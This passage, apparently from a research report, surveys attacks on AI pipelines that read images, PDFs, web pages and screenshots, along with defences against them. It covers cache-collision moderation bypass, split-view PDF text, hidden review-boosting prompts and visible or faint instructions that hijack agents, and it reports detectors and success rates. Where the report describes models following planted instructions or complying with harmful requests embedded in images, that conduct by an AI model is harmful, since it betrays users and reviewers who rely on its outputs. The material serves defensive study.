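Wu and colleagues used this to get a banned picture past a moderator. They had the model Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct check posts for an imaginary cat lovers' club that bans pictures of dogs. The model recognised the dog in a test photograph. The researchers then cleared the cache and submitted the same bytes with different dimensions, which made the image unrecognisable, and the model reported no dog. When they resubmitted the original photograph, the server found its key in the cache and reused the stored result, so the model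 again reported no dog. They demonstrated this with only one model and one pair of images, so the test doesn't provide an attack success rate.

Version 0.9.0 fixes the flaw. GitLab lists 0.7.0 as the first affected version, but Wu and colleagues report that they attacked version 0.6.4, so one of the two is probably wrong. The severity score of 4.2 also looks too low for a server that moderates images. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes an attacker poisoning the cache, yet it rates the effect on integrity, which covers altered data, as none.

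Images with a palette had a similar problem, because they store each pixel as a number that refers to a separate list of colours, and vLLM hashed the numbers but not the list. Two images with the same numbers but different lists can both look normal, and one could show words that the other hides in the background colour. vLLM now converts every image to the same colour format before hashing it and includes the image's dimensions in the hash. For video, it includes the shape of the data. Sound was less exposed because vLLM reduced each recording to a single row of samples, which can have only one shape.

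The cache's security also depends on the hash function. For text prompts, vLLM used Python's built-in hash, which is fast but not designed to resist attackers. Wu and colleagues found another text with the same key in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, at a cost of roughly $0.05. With SHA-256, a hash function designed for security, this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. SHA-256 adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most 20 milliseconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

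Shortening a good hash removes this protection. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3480* (2026), a July advisory, reports that LMCache, an add-on that stores results for vLLM, cut image hashes to 16 bits. That leaves 65,536 possible values, so a set of about 300 different images has an even chance of containing two with the same hash. OSV rates the flaw 3.6, partly because an attacker needs local access, but images can also collide by accident on a busy server. The fix was still awaiting approval when OSV published the entry.

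Some caches deliberately match inputs that are similar but not identical. GPTCache converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a stored answer if a new question's embedding is close enough to a stored one. For about $0.75, Wu and colleagues filled such a cache with 500 questions paired with misleading answers. Real customer-service questions about cancelling a subscription then retrieved a planted answer up to 72% of the time. A stronger hash function can't prevent this, because the cache is designed to match different questions. Having a small model check each match reduced the average rate from 66% to 27%.

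### Old results and shared results

A stored result can be out of date even when its key is correct. Suppose the clerk's assistant indexes the surveyor's web page and stores the photograph, a machine-written caption and the caption's embedding for later searches. The surveyor then replaces the photograph because it shows the wrong roof. If the cache key comes from the web address, as in NVIDIA's Dynamo by default, the next request still gets the old photograph. If the key comes from the content, the new photograph gets a new entry, but the old caption and embedding stay in the search index until someone deletes them.

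A pipeline that ignores the orientation of photographs may cache captions that describe sideways pictures, and those captions remain wrong after an update corrects the software.

Seiden and colleagues measured how long chatbots keep old web content. They took ten of their sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file, a request to stay away that crawlers can ignore. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from both groups, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still did so two weeks later. Only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. The researchers removed pages instead of correcting them, and a search engine may refresh a changed page sooner than it drops a missing one. Still, a publisher who corrects a false statement can't assume that chatbots will stop repeating it within two weeks.

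If all of a server's customers share one cache, one customer can create an entry that another receives. Including the customer's identity in the cache key prevents this, but the server must then process a popular picture once for each customer. Separate entries also protect privacy, because in a shared cache a stored picture gets a faster reply, so someone could submit a picture and learn from the timing whether another customer had already sent it.

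Separating caches by customer would not have protected the cat lovers' club, because the club sends every member's posts to the model through its own account. The server therefore treats all members as one customer, and the attacker's two pictures still share a cache. A platform that works this way needs a separate key for each person who uploads pictures.

### Defences

Parsing each web address only once removes the mismatch between parsers that twice let attackers bypass vLLM's domain list. The pipeline can reject ambiguous characters such as backslashes, rebuild the address from its parsed parts, and use the rebuilt address for both the check and the request. It has to repeat the check at every redirect. Turning redirects off, as vLLM's guide suggests, is simpler but breaks shortened links and other legitimate forwarding. To prevent DNS rebinding, the software can look up the host once,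 check the IP address it gets, and connect to that same IP address.

A list of approved domains suits a server that loads media from a few known places. An assistant that has to open any page a user mentions can't rely on such a list, but it can refuse all internal addresses, as LMDeploy has done since version 0.12.3. An approved domain can still serve untrusted content. The example list in vLLM's guide includes GitHub and Wikimedia's upload server, where members of the public can post files.

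Network isolation limits the damage when these checks fail. Sysdig recommends firewall rules that let a model server contact only the storage for its model files and its logging service. A server with those rules can't fetch the clerk's video, so a separate machine with no access to the internal network has to fetch it. For Amazon's cloud, Sysdig prioritizes requiring the newer version of the metadata service. A program needs a token to use that version and can get one only with a PUT request, so an image loader that sends only GET requests can't use it. Requiring the token protects the credentials but not the databases on the same network.

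Fetching a file once and storing a hash of its bytes protects against content that changes after review. The checker, the user and the model can all work from the stored file as the canonical copy. If a later download has a different hash, the earlier approval no longer applies. Nobody can tell from the hash whether a site made a special page for the agent, but a person can look at the stored page to see what the model read. The pipeline could also fetch the page again through an ordinary browser and compare the two versions, although advertisements and dates will differ on many honest sites. Prices and stock levels need a fresh check immediately before the agent acts, because stored values soon go out of date.

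A complete cache key covers everything that can change the result: the pixels, dimensions and colour format, the preprocessing settings, the model version, and the customer or uploader. Wu and colleagues also recommend adding a secret random value so that attackers can't work out collisions for a weak hash function in advance. That value would not have distinguished the 30-by-100 image from the 100-by-30 one, because the hash function would still have received identical bytes for both. Captions and embeddings need a record of the file they came from, so that an operator who deletes or corrects the file can find and remove them.

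## Text stored inside PDFs and other documents

A PDF page consists mainly of drawing commands. To show a word, the commands select a font, set a position and list character codes. The font contains a drawing, called a glyph, for each code, so a PDF viewer can draw the word without any record of which letters the glyphs represent.

A program that extracts text ignores the drawings and looks up a letter for each code. According to Liu and Ming, it first uses a table in the font that matches codes to Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. If the font has no such table, the program infers the letters from the glyphs' names, and if there are no names either, it treats the codes themselves as Unicode values.

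This second path exists so that people can search a document, copy from it or use a screen reader. The PDF standard is older than language models and doesn't require the two paths to match, yet many pipelines give a model the extracted text as if it were the page. Liu and Ming call a file that exploits a mismatch between them a split-view PDF.

Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable description of the PDF standard, and a language model proposed places where two programs might interpret the same file differently. The researchers then generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF programs, which extracted different text in 72 of the groups. After merging groups with the same cause, they had 25 distinct constructions, which they call extraction gaps. They found no counterpart in earlier research for 14 of these.

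### Four families of gaps

Three of the gaps let a file specify text that differs from what it draws. In one, the font draws an R for a certain character code, but its table maps that code to A, so every R on the page becomes an A in the extracted text. The other two use a feature meant for screen readers, which attaches replacement text to a passage. In the study's example, the page shows SAFE but the extracted text is FRAUD. The altered font table changed the output of all six text-extraction tools in the study. The replacement text affected none of those six, but it did affect five of the ten programs that can both draw pages and extract text.

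Eleven gaps involve text that isn't visible on the page. The letters may be white on white, transparent, too small to see, beyond the edge of the page, covered by a later drawing or on a layer that the file switches off. PDF also has a mode that draws text with neither fill nor outline, and another that uses letters only as a mask for later drawings. Many extractors read the character codes without checking whether anything appeared on the page. All ten programs that both draw pages and extract text returned the transparent text.

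Only these eleven gaps require hidden text. In the other three families, every letter stays visible on the page, so a filter that removes hidden text has no effect.

Three gaps concern reading order. A PDF places each piece of text by its coordinates, and the file can list the pieces in any order. Liu and Ming give an example with six tokens in two columns:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
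| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

A person reading a two-column table row by row gets A B C D E F. If the file lists the whole left column first, an extractor that follows the file's order returns A C E B D F. Suppose the left column of the surveyor's report names three repairs and the right column gives their prices, with the second price left blank. The extracted text lists three repairs followed by two prices, and the model may attach the last price to the wrong repair. Columns and tables are common, so this can happen without an attacker.

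The remaining eight gaps arise because extractors guess when a font lacks information. If a font has no table of letters and gives its glyphs misleading names, the page can show ABC while an extractor that relies on the names returns CAB. In other test files, Liu and Ming deleted one field from the font's description. Viewers still drew the text correctly, but some extractors read the codes in pairs and returned Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. An attacker has less control over this output than over replacement text, but can still corrupt a reference number.

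### Tests on programs and services

Liu and Ming first tested the 25 gaps on 16 programs and libraries that draw PDF pages or extract their text. Every gap worked on at least one of them. Among those that do both, Adobe Acrobat did best, with 9 gaps exposed, and PDFium, the library in Google's Chrome browser, did worst, with 22. LlamaParse, which is built for language models and was the most selective of the text-extraction tools, still exposed 10.

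They then tested seven commercial services through their official APIs, using the models available in March 2026. These were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 from American companies, and GLM-5.1, Qwen-Long and Kimi K2.6 from Chinese ones. The questions were ordinary. Some asked for a summary of a short news article, and the attack succeeded if the summary repeated a planted claim that the page didn't show. Others asked for a short answer. In one file, the page showed the review code LARK-27, but the extracted text added XQ9 to it, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the longer code.

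The number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Liu and Ming counted a gap as exposed if an attack succeeded in at least one of ten calls. This rule is lenient, but most attacks that worked at all worked nearly every time. Of the 69 combinations of gap and service in which a summary attack succeeded at least once, 65 had at least eight successes in ten calls. For short answers, 96 of 100 did. Ten calls are too few to determine the exact rate, since even ten successes are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

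As a control, the researchers removed the gap from each file and asked the same questions. They ran each of the 36 combinations of gap and task five times on each of seven services, for a total of 1,260 runs. None produced the planted claim or answer, so the models were not arriving at the attacker's content by chance.

Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 gaps and GPT-5.4 exposed 21, although Anthropic and OpenAI send page images along with the text. Evidently, a model can still answer from the wrong text when it also receives a correct image of the page.

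### The same model behind different software

The results changed when Liu and Ming accessed the same models by other routes. The table gives the number of gaps exposed, out of 25.

| Model | Official API | Web chat | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Azure) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Bedrock) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | not tested |
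| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | not tested |

No route was consistently safer. Microsoft's Azure seems to remove some text with degenerate geometry, such as text off the page or with no height, but it let the altered font tables through. Sonnet's web chat had four more gaps than its API, so a company that tests one can't assume the result holds for the other.

Changing the model while keeping the software had less effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability but exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each exposed 21. GPT-5.5 exposed 18, because it closed three of the four gaps that Azure also closed. These were the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study, so the counts may not match the services of December 2026. But a more capable successor is not evidence that the gaps have been fixed unless the provider has also changed how it reads PDFs.

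Running a model on one's own computer doesn't avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications for this, extract a PDF's text themselves. Liu and Ming inspected what the applications passed to the model and found the wrong text for 16 gaps with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio, which timed out on three others.

Extractors make different mistakes, so the errors in a service's output can reveal which software it uses. A four-page test file distinguished all 16 processing stacks. In a commercial service, later cleaning steps can obscure these differences, so an auditor may learn only the general kind of extractor. An attacker could use the same test to choose which gap to exploit in a particular service.

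### Reading the page as an image

A pipeline can avoid all four families by rendering each page as an image and giving the model only that image. Gemini 3's web chat appeared to do this, since it exposed no gaps on one-page files. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages and kept the attack on the last one. The chat exposed none of the 25 gaps at 40 and 80 pages, but 21 at 120 pages. Those 21 included all 14 gaps based on declared or unseen text, one of the three reading-order gaps and six of the eight font gaps.

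The web chat had presumably switched to text extraction between 80 and 120 pages. Liu and Ming suspect the reason was cost, which rises with every page the service has to render. The service doesn't notify the user of the switch, and an attacker can trigger it by padding a document. With a long file, the web chat was even more exposed than the API, which had failed on 12 gaps with short files.

Rendering the pages as images is a good fix only if the service does it for documents of every length, or reports when it has stopped. Reading text from images introduces its own errors, and it can also let through text in a colour so close to the background that software can read it but people can't.

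### Hidden prompts in academic manuscripts

Most hidden text found in real documents uses the simplest methods. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in their manuscripts, aimed at language models that peer reviewers use to write their reviews. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Fifteen contained short orders to praise the paper or recommend accepting it. The other three outlined a full review, with strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The prompts were in white or microscopic type, and several were nearly identical, which suggests copying. The true number of such manuscripts is probably higher, because an author can hide a prompt in the version for reviewers and delete it before publishing.

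These prompts did not always work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and found that the model praised the paper just as highly without it and ignored its request to leave out weaknesses. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Other researchers whom Lin cites raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99 with injected text, so a better-designed prompt can have a large effect. An author can also hide an instruction behind visible text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used a font that displayed an ordinary phrase about copyright, while text extraction returned an instruction.

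Some authors defended their prompts as traps for reviewers who broke the rules against using AI. Lin rejects this defence because catching them does not require asking for a favourable review. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, similarly treated prompts that seek a good review as misconduct and prompts that detect AI use as acceptable.

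*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the next year's organisers themselves hid an instruction in every submitted PDF to detect AI-written reviews. The instruction told a model to include two particular phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. That list allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer is very unlikely to write both phrases by accident. The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of those people.

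This is unusually good evidence that hidden PDF text works outside the laboratory, because the reviewers were writing real reviews with tools they chose themselves. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it may have caught only the most careless users. The count isn't an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being detected. In the organisers' trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues note that the result may depend on how a model reads the PDF.

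Hidden text in a file does not prove who put it there, and the method nearly harmed an innocent author when NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, adopted it in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer converted a paper from PDF to Word, which made the hidden prompt visible. Auer blamed the authors and rejected the paper, then withdrew the objection after finding a prompt in a second paper.

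Prompts have also appeared in journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a publisher retracted a biomechanics paper that contained one. Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, found another in a preprint, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph around them. Brown searched the PDF for the word "Ignore", which worked because a PDF viewer searches the text layer.

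The same trick has been used in court filings. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes a motion filed in Connecticut in July 2026 that included three-point white text telling any AI model to agree with the motion. The court sanctioned the plaintiff. According to Techdirt's *prompt injection* page, the plaintiff had responded to being caught by hiding more text.

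Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence the screening. More than 90% of those insertions gave no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. A search for commands would miss these insertions, and like the planted claims in Liu and Ming's tests, they contain no command for a model to refuse.

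### Finding a mismatch before the model reads the file

Liu and Ming built a scanner that inspects a PDF's structure without rendering its pages. It looks for replacement text, undrawn letters, switched-off layers, incomplete fonts and similar features. On a collection of 4,722 academic PDFs, it took less than 0.3 seconds per paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering the pages and reading them with OCR.

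The scanner found all 25 gaps in the study's test files, but Liu and Ming had written its rules for those files. They measured its false findings on the academic papers and on 5,000 PDFs from the web. Signs of declared text and of unseen text each appeared in fewer than 0.5% of files, but the scanner reported a high-confidence font problem in 6.81% of the academic papers, or about 320. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these and found no attacks. The cause was mostly TeX, a typesetting system common in the sciences, which often embeds fonts without a table of letters. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer check, but not blocking files based on its results alone. The paper's reviewers objected that the scanner's fixed rules give an operator no way to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

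Filters that delete hidden text catch fewer cases. The extraction tool OpenDataLoader removed nearly zero-size text and text on switched-off layers, but let through white, transparent and covered text. Kimi's software removed most separate hidden paragraphs, but often let through a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line, which is enough to change the LARK-27 code.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) compares a document's extracted text with its rendered pages. The tool splits the document into blocks of text and looks for wording similar to ten phrases typical of hidden prompts. For each suspicious block, it renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block, reads that area with OCR and checks which extracted words are missing from the image. The method doesn't need to know how the text was hidden. Checking only suspicious blocks reduces the amount of OCR, and a paper can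 discuss prompt injection openly without setting off an alarm.

PhantomLint flagged all 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and preprints, and correctly did not flag six documents whose prompts were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, it raised three alarms, all false, for a false-positive rate of 0.092%. The ICML organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them by then or the tool missed them.

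The perfect score on real documents slightly overstates how well PhantomLint works. Murray found many of those documents by searching the web for phrases close to the ones on PhantomLint's list, and a prompt with unfamiliar wording might never reach the OCR step. Hidden skills in a résumé would probably go undetected for the same reason. Text in the wrong order would probably go undetected too, because every extracted word also appears on the page. PhantomLint is also slow, taking 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, 10,000 papers would take almost eight days, while Liu and Ming's scanner would need less than an hour on their faster machine.

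In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) instead generated all their documents. Their benchmark has 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents, and 9,774 of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction. Many of the harmless files are altered copies of the same base documents, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing that a file has been edited. Related files never appear in both the training and test sets.

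The best detector combined the extracted words with features of the drawing commands, such as white or off-page text. On 2,919 test files, it missed 2 of 973 injected PDFs and raised 78 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.960 out of 1. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, found 25% of the attacks. It received only the extracted text, which does not record whether a sentence was visible on the page.

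A simple word-frequency model did better than the combined detector, with a perfect score. It had learned to recognise marker words that the benchmark's generator put around each injection, so it would be useless on other documents. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed those markers before training the combined detector. They also shuffled the labels as a check, and the detector's F1 score fell to 0.500.

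The detector correctly classified 95.9% of the files in the matched pairs, each made up of an injected file and an altered harmless one. That figure implies that nearly all of its false alarms came from the altered harmless files, about 8% of which it flagged. Its error rate in an office would depend on how many real PDFs resemble those files, which a benchmark of synthetic one-page files can't show. The detector also did worse than guessing on unfamiliar attacks that spelled out instructions in the first letters of successive lines or words, giving the injected file the higher score in only 42.4% of pairs.

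The two sets of results can't be used to rank the tools, because PhantomLint was tested on real documents chosen for familiar phrases and the combined detector was tested on artificial ones with close controls. Neither was built to find a false price. To find one, a pipeline has to compare all the text on a page with the page image, whatever the text says. One of the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built for résumés does this by giving a vision model the page image and the extracted text. It has the model identify passages that appear only in the text and judge whether someone hid them deliberately. hireEZ now uses both detectors in its products.

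### Hidden text in web pages

A web page's HTML can also contain text that a person doesn't see. A browser applies style rules that decide what appears, while a pipeline may extract the text and drop the rules. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tested eight places to hide an instruction in a page, including comments in the code, fully transparent text and labels for screen readers.

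Many website owners put injections where visitors won't see them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, about 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as HTML comments, data for search engines and the headers that a server sends before the page. Headers contained 7,887 of them, and these can affect a model only if the pipeline passes headers to it. Of the injections in ordinary page elements that the researchers could still load, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The most common way to hide the text was low contrast with the background, followed by covering it with another element.

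Many of these injections were written to defend websites. The survey counted 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to make a bot reveal itself. The largest group, at 8,894, was meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense. Attempts to promote a product or a reputation were less common, at 1,521.

How often a model follows injected instructions depends on the form in which it receives the page. The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages in four forms. With plain text, some of the smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections. When the pipeline kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Structure can show a model that a sentence comes from a comment or a hidden element, and conversion to plain text removes that information. The pages were sampled from the existing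 web, so an injection designed for a particular model might succeed more often.

Preserving a document's structure can also let hidden text through. *When Skills Lie* (2026) examines skill files, which contain instructions for how an AI agent should carry out a task. A person reviewing the formatted file doesn't see its HTML comments, but the agent receives the raw text and treats the whole file as instructions. Comments are easy to recognise, so deleting them before the agent reads the file is a simple way to close this gap. Low-contrast and covered text is harder to remove because software has to render the page to determine what a person would see.

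## Text read from pixels

A pipeline can read the words in a picture with an OCR program or a vision model. An OCR program writes a transcript, which the pipeline adds to the prompt as ordinary text. A vision model encodes the whole picture as vectors and interprets the words along with everything else. Unless someone asks for a transcript, it doesn't produce one that a text filter could check.

The choice also affects how often a model obeys a planted command. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B the same 89 documents in three forms. The planted commands were to add a marker to the answer or to format it in a particular way. The model followed 71.0% of them when given the original text, 41.8% when given an OCR transcript of the page images and 1.1% when given the page images. Correcting the OCR errors in the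 commands raised the transcript figure by only about three percentage points.

The researchers also compared text with page images on six models, using 191 documents. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for commands to add a marker and commands to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase.

| Model | Add marker: text | Add marker: image | Replace answer: text | Replace answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
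| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Images lowered every rate, but Qwen still replaced its answer 78% of the time. The advantage can also nearly disappear when an attacker tries several wordings. In a test with each command on its own page, Qwen's gap between text and images for added markers shrank from 37 points with one wording to 3 points with eight, though GPT-5-nano's gap remained.

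The models could often transcribe commands that they didn't follow. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 91% of the marker commands planted in images when asked to, but carried out only 38%. Training may have taught these models to treat words in a picture as part of the scene, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Some models are less accurate when they receive page images instead of text. On questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's score fell from 59 to 37 out of 100. GPT-5-nano lost about a tenth of its score, and the other four models lost little or nothing.

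### How OCR works

A typical OCR program first looks for regions of the picture that contain text. It can miss a pale stamp or a handwritten correction, and it can mistake a pattern, such as a row of roof tiles, for letters.

The program then orders the regions, usually from top to bottom and left to right. This step can attach a price to the wrong repair even if every character is read correctly, much as text extraction can with a two-column PDF.

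Next it recognises the characters. Most errors at this step come from characters with similar shapes, such as 1 and 7 or 0 and O, and a decimal point or minus sign is small enough to disappear. Thienpreecha and Subramanian list font, colour, resolution and scanning artefacts among the factors that can change the result.

Many systems finish by correcting the transcript with a language model, which replaces unlikely strings with likely ones. It will turn "rcof" into "roof", but it may also turn an unusual surname into a common word or complete a sentence that the scanner cut off. These mistakes are harder to notice than misread letters because they look like normal text. A vision model that reads a page directly can make the same kind of mistake, since it also predicts likely words.

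### One wrong digit on an invoice

Suppose the roofer sends the insurance clerk a photographed invoice listing 640 for tiles, 480 for labour and 80 for waste removal, with a total of 1,200. A crease crosses the 1 in the total, and the OCR program reads it as a 7. The assistant copies 7,200 into the amount field of a payment tool, and the tool pays the roofer 6,000 too much.

No attacker was involved, and the payment tool received a valid number with no record of the crease. Adding up the three items would have caught the error, because they total 1,200. International bank account numbers contain check digits that reveal any single wrong digit. An invoice that shows only a total has neither safeguard, so the software would need to compare the total with the agreed estimate.

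Even an accurate OCR program makes enough errors to matter. If it reads each character correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread a six-character amount on about 60 of every 10,000 invoices.

Words can change in the same way. Changing one letter turns "storm damage is not covered" into "storm damage is now covered", which reverses the meaning. A language model that corrects the transcript may miss the error because both sentences are good English.

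### Disrupting an answer and choosing it

An attacker could try to cause such a misreading by slightly altering a picture's pixels. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested how much control this gives. They altered seven images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, to try to make a model produce one of seven phrases, such as a web address or a request for a card number. They then compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open models, with one answer in each pair to the original image and the other to the altered version.

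The answer changed in 66.4% of pairs, as measured by text similarity. Three models changed their answers at least 98.6% of the time, while the fourth, BLIP-2, showed no change in 2,205 pairs. Only 50 pairs (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself. In one of those two, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had to transcribe a screenshot of code but instead described a web browser and included the attacker's address.

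One test image was a shipping bill. DeepSeek-VL-1.3B normally named the vendor as Zertron Corporation. With the altered image, it described a payment receipt from "Ztehan Corporation" and invented bank account fields. The attacker had wanted the model to ask for a card number, so Liu and Lao count this as a partial injection. The wrong vendor name is a serious error for someone processing the bill, but the attacker did not choose it and could not have used it to direct a payment.

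These results set no upper limit on how well such attacks can work. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the method that transferred the changes to ordinary photographs seems to have lost much of the phrase. Making a model choose one of a few items is also much easier than controlling the text it produces. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) used small pixel changes to make five older open models select a particular item on a web page. The average attack success rate was 62.8% when the altered picture covered 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% when it covered 10%.

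### Visible instructions

Plainly visible text gives an attacker more control over what a model writes or does. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, added one line to the top of document images while the user asked an ordinary question about each document. The line gave the opening of the reply the attacker wanted, rather than arguing for a different task. A model could comply and still answer the user's question.

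Across 100 tasks, the attack made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 issue the exact tool call the attacker wanted 47% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85% of the time. The success rate against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 was 6% before another model began rewriting the line in response to their answers, with up to 50 rounds of 32 attempts. An attacker who can't query the target succeeds less often. Lines tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 worked against GPT-5.5 in 20% of tasks.

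Agents that operate a computer through screenshots also encounter text written by strangers. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test pages with visible malicious instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. Some of the agents tested also read the page's HTML, so only the results from screenshot-based agents are evidence about text read from pixels. Among those agents, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the attacker's task in 16.7% of cases on a copy of BBC News and 46.2% on a copy of Messenger. Sonnet 3.5 ranged from 0% to 51.3% on the same two sites.

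The user's request also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested as a browser agent, attempted the malicious task 96.7% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails and 16.7% when asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so an instruction to send another fits the task.

Printed signs can have the same effect on machines with cameras, so an attacker needs only a place to put a sign, not access to a file or website. *CHAI* (2025) tested signs on a drone choosing where to land, a driving system and an object-tracking system, with attack success rates of up to 93%. The signs also misled a real robotic vehicle.

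### Text too faint or small for people

Software can detect text with too little contrast for people to notice, because it compares pixel values. If the background has a brightness of 250 and the letters 245, few people would see the letters, but all of them are still present in the data. Resizing and transparency can also reveal text to software that people don't see.

In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that nearly invisible text in a screenshot could direct Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The researchers put pale blue instructions on a yellow background, captured them with Comet's own screenshot tool and asked the assistant about the image, and it followed the instructions. They suspected that Comet used OCR but couldn't confirm it. They also found that another browser, Fellou, followed instructions in visible text on a page when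 the user had only asked it to go there. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and they published demonstrations without success rates.

Very small text is less reliable as an attack, because models also have trouble reading it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful requests into images at twelve font sizes. At 6 pixels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1.2% of the requests and Mistral-Large-3 with 15.0%. At 10 pixels, the rates were 21.6% and 73.5%, and larger type made little further difference. Heavy blur reduced Claude's compliance rate to 0.7%.

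The Cisco researchers had told the models to follow the instructions in the image and had switched off the hosting service's safety filters. Their figures therefore measure whether a model can read a harmful request and will refuse it, not how often text in a document overrides what the user asked for.

### Cisco's study of restored readability

Two of the Cisco researchers, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), then tried to make unreadable images work as attacks again in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*. Using four models that compute embeddings for both pictures and text, they adjusted each image's pixels to bring its embedding closer to that of the original request. They changed pixels by at most 12.5% of the brightness range. The process took about two and a half hours per image and did not require access to the target models.

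The test used 50 requests that had worked as text on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had failed on both as degraded images, so both models started at 0% by selection. After the changes, Claude complied with 28% of the requests in heavily blurred images and 22% of those in images rotated by 90 degrees. GPT-4o complied with 10% and 16%, respectively.

The gains had two causes. With heavy blur, the changes mainly restored readability, cutting Claude's empty answers from 39 of the 50 images to 14. With rotated text, Claude's refusals also fell from 27 to 19, which suggests that small changes can make a model less likely to refuse a request it can read. For GPT-4o at 6 pixels, the changes cut the number of images it couldn't read from 35 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28, and it complied with only one request.

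The true effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Models' answers vary, so some images that failed once might have succeeded on a second try unchanged, and the paper doesn't report retrying them that way. Mistral's rate fell on three of the five kinds of degraded image. Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a blog post about the work, argues that the altered images would get past an OCR filter. That is plausible, since conventional OCR struggles with blur, but the researchers did not test any detector.

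### Defences

The most direct defence is to run OCR on an image and search the transcript for instructions, but this can catch only text that the OCR program recognises. The pipeline should also keep the transcript out of the prompt if the model doesn't need it, because Qwen followed commands in OCR text far more often than commands in images.

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with a contrast correction and a measure of how smooth the screenshot is. The correction inverts pixels brighter than 240. For example, text at 235 differs by only 15 levels from a background at 250. Inverting the background to 5 increases the difference to 230, so OCR can read the text easily. If the text is also above 240, the correction inverts both and the difference stays the same.

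SnapGuard had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o with a detection prompt, and took 1.8 seconds per screenshot instead of 14.5. A detector would score 0.75 if, for example, it missed a quarter of the attacks and a quarter of its alarms were false. A simpler rule that blocked all low-contrast text would also block watermarks, greyed-out buttons and many footnotes.

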